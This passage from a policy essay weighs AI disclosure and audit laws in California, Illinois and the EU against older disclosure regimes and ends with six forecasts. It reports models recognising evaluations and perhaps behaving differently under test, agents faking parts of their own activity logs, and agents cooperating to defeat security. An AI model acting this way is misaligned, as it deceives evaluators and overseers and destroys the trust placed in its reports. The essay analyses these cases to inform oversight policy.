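Testing has a further weakness if the model can tell it is being tested. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. Shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for a group of people. According to Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of the conversations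 in one set of automated tests. Models have improved a great deal since then.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, though not necessarily. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect when a car was being tested in a laboratory, but a model might pick up a similar habit in training without anyone intending it, if the company rewards good behaviour mostly in situations that look like tests. An outside evaluator who repeated the developer's test would then get the same reassuring result. The published number would be accurate, but readers would draw the wrong conclusion about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

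More testing of the same kind won't solve this. Evaluators would also need logs of models in real use and the power to run tests that closely resemble it. Both require much deeper access than a few weeks with a model before release. The Hugging Face attack was revealing partly because the agents did things the test wasn't meant to measure, and METR could examine what they had done.

### Proposals to make outside testing compulsory

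Illinois has passed the first AI safety audit requirement in the United States. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in January 2028. They measure each company against its own framework, so the outcome depends heavily on what the company wrote. For example, a developer that promises five named tests and skips one would fail, while a competitor that promises "appropriate testing" could run two and pass.

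California took a softer approach in September 2026 with two laws. SB 813 sets up a process for approving independent verification organisations, which can assess models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The review system is voluntary, according to a news report reproduced by the California State Senate.

Newsom then moved closer to the kind of law he had vetoed. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) cited agents that had worked together to defeat companies' security. A report followed in November, with advice from a group of experts. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), it recommends that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards, and that independent testers check models throughout training,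 development and deployment. Companies would have to report more incidents, and the state could order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the legislature and the next governor will decide whether to adopt the recommendations.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a federal version the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess risks and submit to outside testing. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his proposal might require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

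Evaluators based inside a company would have a better chance of seeing unreleased models and of noticing when practice departs from the framework. American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants for similar reasons. But people who work beside a company's staff for years can grow sympathetic to them. In the study of factory audits, teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded slightly fewer violations. Rotating evaluators would help if there were enough of them.

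There may not be enough qualified people to check the disclosures. Suppose five developers each release six important models a year, and a proper outside test takes a team four weeks. That is 120 team-weeks, or more than two teams working every week of the year. If the state wants tests during training and development as well as at release, it needs about seven teams. Very few people can do this work, and the companies they would be checking compete to hire them. Three people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify* have since moved, one each to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

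David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to Amodei's plan on other grounds. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that he called it "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The worry is reasonable, because required testing costs little extra for a company that already tests extensively but may cost a smaller rival a lot. A revenue threshold like California's would spare most small companies, but not a well-funded challenger that had just crossed it. Capture is also a stronger objection to letting companies write the standards than to having someone test their models.

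Companies also have legitimate security concerns. Useful tests of dangerous abilities often require a version of the model without its safeguards, and each additional person with access makes theft or misuse a little easier. Testing on the developer's premises reduces this risk, but the developer controls the equipment there and may see what the evaluators are looking for.

Newsom's warning that the bill he vetoed could create a false sense of security applies equally to testing. No test shows that a model is safe in every situation, but a certificate could persuade the public that the model is. Evaluators therefore have good reason to publish what they tested, what access they had and what they could not examine. Under the current agreements of METR and the AI Security Institute, a company can withhold some of that information.

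## The argument from older regimes to AI rules, premise by premise

AI laws require developers to make the same kinds of statements that other companies have made for years about minerals, labour and emissions. A pessimist about the AI laws could argue as follows:

1. Disclosure duties without verification produced vague statements.
2. These duties changed companies' conduct very little.
3. The lack of verification caused both failures.
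4. The AI rules lack the same parts of verification.
5. Nothing about AI makes up for the missing parts.
6. The AI rules will therefore produce vague statements and change little.

All five premises are plausible, but the conclusion is less certain than any one of them. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be a 33 per cent chance that all five were. Even if a premise were false, the AI rules could still fail for a different reason.

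### What the older duties produced

Most modern slavery statements are vague, but the other disclosures are not. Conflict-minerals filings often describe the company's inquiry at length and then report that the company could not determine where the metal came from. Emissions reports contain exact figures, some of them far below what researchers measured from aircraft. Unverified statements were often uninformative or wrong, but how they failed depended on what the law required.

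AI disclosures will probably follow the same pattern. Developers' descriptions of their training data are already vague, and their incident counts are more precise but may be incomplete. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two counts may not be comparable, OpenAI may have discovered some incidents after it published its figure, and no court has tested the allegation. But a reader who saw only the public figure could not have known whether it was complete.

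The choice of precedents may make disclosure look worse than it is. Mine safety and restaurant hygiene would give a more optimistic picture. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* similarly argues that two leading critics ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. This is a good reply to the claim that disclosure always fails, but a weaker one to the claim about unverified disclosure, because government inspectors had already established the facts in the mines and kitchens.

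The claim that the older duties changed little is harder to defend, because companies did respond, though often not as legislators wanted. Buyers left eastern Congo before any company had filed a conflict-minerals report, and some American power companies moved emissions to plants that did not have to report. An AI developer could respond to SB 53 by keeping a risky model for internal use or by deleting a specific promise from its framework. The older record suggests that developers will make changes that improve their statements, whether or not they make anyone safer.

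### Other explanations for the failures

The Gujarat experiment, in which better audits sharply reduced false reports, is the best evidence that weak verification leads to inaccurate statements. But the plants there could easily have found out how much they polluted, whereas many companies in the other regimes did not know the facts they had to report.

A hearing-aid maker may be many suppliers away from the mine that produced its tantalum. If it asks everyone and honestly reports that it could not identify the mine, an auditor can only confirm that it asked. AI developers are much closer to the facts, because they choose the training data, run the tests and keep the logs. If distant suppliers were the main problem with conflict-minerals reports, AI disclosures should be better even without more checking. But developers do not know everything their models do, as OpenAI's late discovery of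 the Hugging Face attack showed.

Smugglers also corrupted the evidence about minerals before it reached the companies. Something similar can now happen inside an AI company. METR found that agents in OpenAI's systems had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A developer that relied on those logs in good faith could publish a false incident report, just as a phone maker can be wrong about where its coltan came from because it trusted the tag on the bag.

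A third possibility is that few people read the statements or know how to use them. This is close to the view of Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, American law professors who have studied loan documents, medical consent forms and the terms that people accept online. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Ben-Shahar writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". In *The Failure of Mandated Discourse* (2011), he and Schneider blame the politics that lead to disclosure laws, the incentives of the companies that have to disclose and people's limited ability to use what they receive. On this view, verification would only make unread documents more accurate. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they advise policymakers to work out which problems need real regulation and what kind would help.

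Their argument about readers applies better to AB 2013 than to SB 53. Legislators presented training-data summaries as information for the public, but nobody expects consumers to study a frontier AI framework before choosing a chatbot. The likely readers of a framework are officials, journalists and watchdogs such as the Midas Project, which alleged a breach after comparing two OpenAI documents. Their argument about politics applies to SB 53 as well. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators dropped the bill's audit requirement to address opponents' concerns. They kept the duty to publish.

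In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil are more hopeful. They accept that disclosure policies are often ineffective or counterproductive, but argue that such policies can succeed if the information is accurate, the rules keep ahead of companies looking for loopholes, and the policy focuses on what ordinary citizens need. AB 2013 does badly on all three. Nobody is responsible for checking accuracy, "may include copyrighted material" is an easy loophole, and a novelist still can't find out whether a developer used her book. Fung and colleagues' conditions suggest redesigning such a law, whereas Ben-Shahar and Schneider would probably replace it.

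The lack of verification was therefore a major cause of inaccurate statements where companies knew the facts, but only one of several causes where they did not. This uncertainty affects the choice of remedy more than the prediction. If the main problem were that readers did not care about the summaries, AB 2013 would still disappoint, but auditing the summaries would not fix it.

### Europe and the American states

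The claim that AI rules lack verification is true of AB 2013 and mostly true of SB 53, although SB 53 requires large developers to keep the promises they publish. New York's oversight office has not started work, and Illinois's annual audits have not begun.

California is setting up parts of a verification system but doesn't yet require anyone to use them. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that the state must publish its criteria for independent verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and that its register of AI auditors starts in 2029. Developers have some reason to volunteer for an assessment, because they can cite it if someone later sues over harm from their AI, although it won't settle the case. Compulsory testing, which the governor's advisers recommended in November, needs a new law. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028,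 unless two thirds of legislators voted to treat it as urgent.

The EU's rules contain most of the parts of a disclosure regime, including a template and large fines, but no public register. However, unused powers achieved little in the older regimes, and we will know much more about the European rules once the AI Office has examined a provider's records and published its findings.

European checks could also make American disclosures more reliable. A developer that has given the AI Office a detailed report on a model takes a risk by telling California something different. Britain's listed companies were in a similar position when they had to publish their emissions, because European verifiers had already checked the figures for their plants. But the AI Office keeps most of what it receives confidential, so only officials could spot a contradiction, and they would need permission to share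 what they know.

The prediction of failure is therefore strongest for AB 2013, fairly strong for SB 53 and weakest for the EU, where companies will probably complete the forms, but with uncertain accuracy.

### What could take the place of checking

One advantage of some AI rules over the older regimes is that they cover fewer companies. If a trained reader needs 40 hours to compare a company's new statement with its earlier promises and public record, reading statements from the 22,000 organisations that Britain's modern slavery duty covers would take 880,000 hours a year, or about 500 full-time staff. Ten large AI developers that each release six models a year would produce 60 reports, which two people could read at the same rate. AB 2013 lacks this advantage because it covers small companies too.

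Developers also hold most of the relevant facts in their own records. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that companies already produce much of this information for their own use, so sharing it adds little burden. Investigators can also demand records that exist. California learned about the 80 incidents by asking OpenAI, although the state complains that the company refused to give details.

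Litigants can obtain such records too, but often late. The California report gives the example of tobacco companies, whose own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they publicly emphasised doubt. Strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. Lawsuits eventually revealed what the companies knew, but the main settlement with American states came only in 1998. Lawsuits against AI companies have moved faster, and authors have already inspected OpenAI's training data under a court order. But a model may be obsolete before the case about it reaches trial.

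Outsiders can also test a released model directly, which nobody could do with a company's claim to have interviewed agency workers. Bommasani and colleagues expect outside testers to find problems that developers miss, because thousands of people with varied backgrounds are willing to test, but they warn that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a "safe harbour", meaning protection from account bans and lawsuits for testing in the public interest.

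The disadvantages mostly come from what outsiders can't see, such as unreleased models and confidential incident reports. Companies under the older regimes had trade secrets too, but a smelter had no equivalent of an unreleased model, which may be more dangerous than the public ones and known only to staff.

Models also change faster than most of the products in the older regimes. If a developer releases a new model every two months, five of the last six models will already have successors at each annual audit. More frequent testing would need more experts, and there are already too few.

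Outsiders have a good chance of catching a false test score for a released model, or a framework that contradicts a company's other publications. They have little chance of catching an incomplete incident count, or a falsely reassuring account of a model used only internally. The claim that nothing replaces verification is therefore mostly false for released models, though it is mostly true for everything else.

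### Disclosure as a first step

Supporters of the AI laws can accept much of the pessimist's argument and still want disclosure now. Governor Newsom asked for the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, and a group of academics and policy researchers published it in June 2025. It describes transparency as a means to accountability that often needs verification to work fully, an approach it calls "trust but verify". Senator Scott Wiener then expanded SB 53 based on the report's recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025).

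Bommasani and colleagues also discuss the objection that disclosure can become "transparency washing", a pursuit of openness that changes nothing. They reply that published information lets journalists, academics and campaigners pressure companies, and that governments should plan in advance how they will use it.

*Trust but Verify*, the later guide to implementing SB 53, argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may be bad, but that waiting leaves the public exposed. It supports disclosure as a way to produce evidence in the meantime. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) agrees that mandated transparency is "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

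The historical examples in the California report give less support to disclosure alone. The report cites pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as cases where government protected the public without crippling an industry, but all three depended mainly on rules about conduct or products, not on company disclosures. Its tobacco case includes a disclosure duty, the 1966 requirement for a one-line warning on cigarette packets. Companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning, and weak federal regulation overrode tougher state efforts.

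A weak first rule can therefore block a stronger one later. Americans for Responsible Innovation raises a similar concern about making SB 53 the national standard, and quotes Newsom's remark that the law "does a little, not enough". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that several states are converging on published safety frameworks while the federal government opposes state regulation, so a national law that copied SB 53 and barred states from going further is a real possibility.

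The older regimes give mixed evidence on whether disclosure leads to stronger rules. The audit requirement for conflict minerals lapsed, and American food regulators stopped sampling nutrition labels. Britain took 11 years to introduce a bill with fines for its modern slavery duty, and Australia took eight to announce a tougher rule. California has moved much faster, with two laws on auditors and a set of recommendations within a year of SB 53 taking effect. But the Hugging Face break-in prompted much of this activity, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it, so the evidence for going further did not come from SB 53.

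The break-in went unreported partly because California followed the expert report's advice. Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a narrow list of reportable harms, so that minor reports would not bury important ones, and revising it regularly. Defenders of the law can fairly say that revision is the next stage of the plan. That defence will be much less convincing if the legislature has not widened the definition by the end of 2027.

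Other critics regard disclosure duties mainly as a burden. Brookings' *The Efficacy of Information Policy*, an economist's review of *Full Disclosure*, cites the reviewer's earlier finding that government failure may cost considerably more than the market failures it is supposed to correct. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* is more favorable to SB 53 but warns that the quarterly risk summaries could become "a mere administrative formality" and hide real dangers in paperwork.

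The cost argument is weak against SB 53's heaviest duties, which apply only to very large developers. It is stronger against AB 2013, which requires a two-person company to publish a summary that may go unread. Reason's worry about formality is more serious, but the obvious response is to pay someone to analyse the summaries. Scrapping them would save large developers very little.

### Six predictions

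The parts of the argument that hold up imply some predictions, and events could prove any of them wrong. The percentages are rough judgements.

1. California's first yearly summary of SB 53 incident reports, due from January 2027, will count fewer than ten incidents and describe no case in which officials tested a developer's account against other evidence (75 per cent). The legal definition is narrow, and the California report notes that people often ignore even compulsory duties to report harm, such as bad reactions to vaccines. Ten or more incidents, or one such test, would refute this.

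2. By 31 December 2027 California will not have won a penalty or settlement under SB 53 for a false statement that its own officials were the first to discover (90 per cent). Journalists, insiders and victims have found nearly all the problems so far. A single case that began with an official reading a company's filing would refute this.

3. By the same date the EU's AI Office will have publicly found at least one training-data summary missing or incomplete, but will not have found one false by comparing it with the provider's data (60 per cent). Silence from the Office would refute this, and so would a finding of falsehood based on a provider's records.

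4. By the end of 2027 at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta will list the websites they crawled in a European summary, while none of the four will do so in its AB 2013 statement (60 per cent). The same companies would be describing much the same data, so the contrast would be good evidence that a template and a large fine matter. Missing lists in Europe, or equally detailed statements in California, would refute this.

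5. At least two of those four developers will have fewer specific promises in their safety frameworks on 1 January 2028 than they had when SB 53 took effect two years earlier (60 per cent). A specific promise means a named test, a numerical limit or a fixed deadline. SB 53 penalises broken promises but not vague ones. A comparison of the published versions that found a decline at one company or none would refute this.

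6. During 2027 METR and Britain's AI Security Institute will between them publicly contradict a developer's risk rating of a released model no more than once (70 per cent). Outsiders can repeat tests on released models, so developers have good reason to be accurate about them. Two cases in which either body rated a model as more dangerous than its developer did would refute this, and would suggest that even the disclosures outsiders can check are unreliable.
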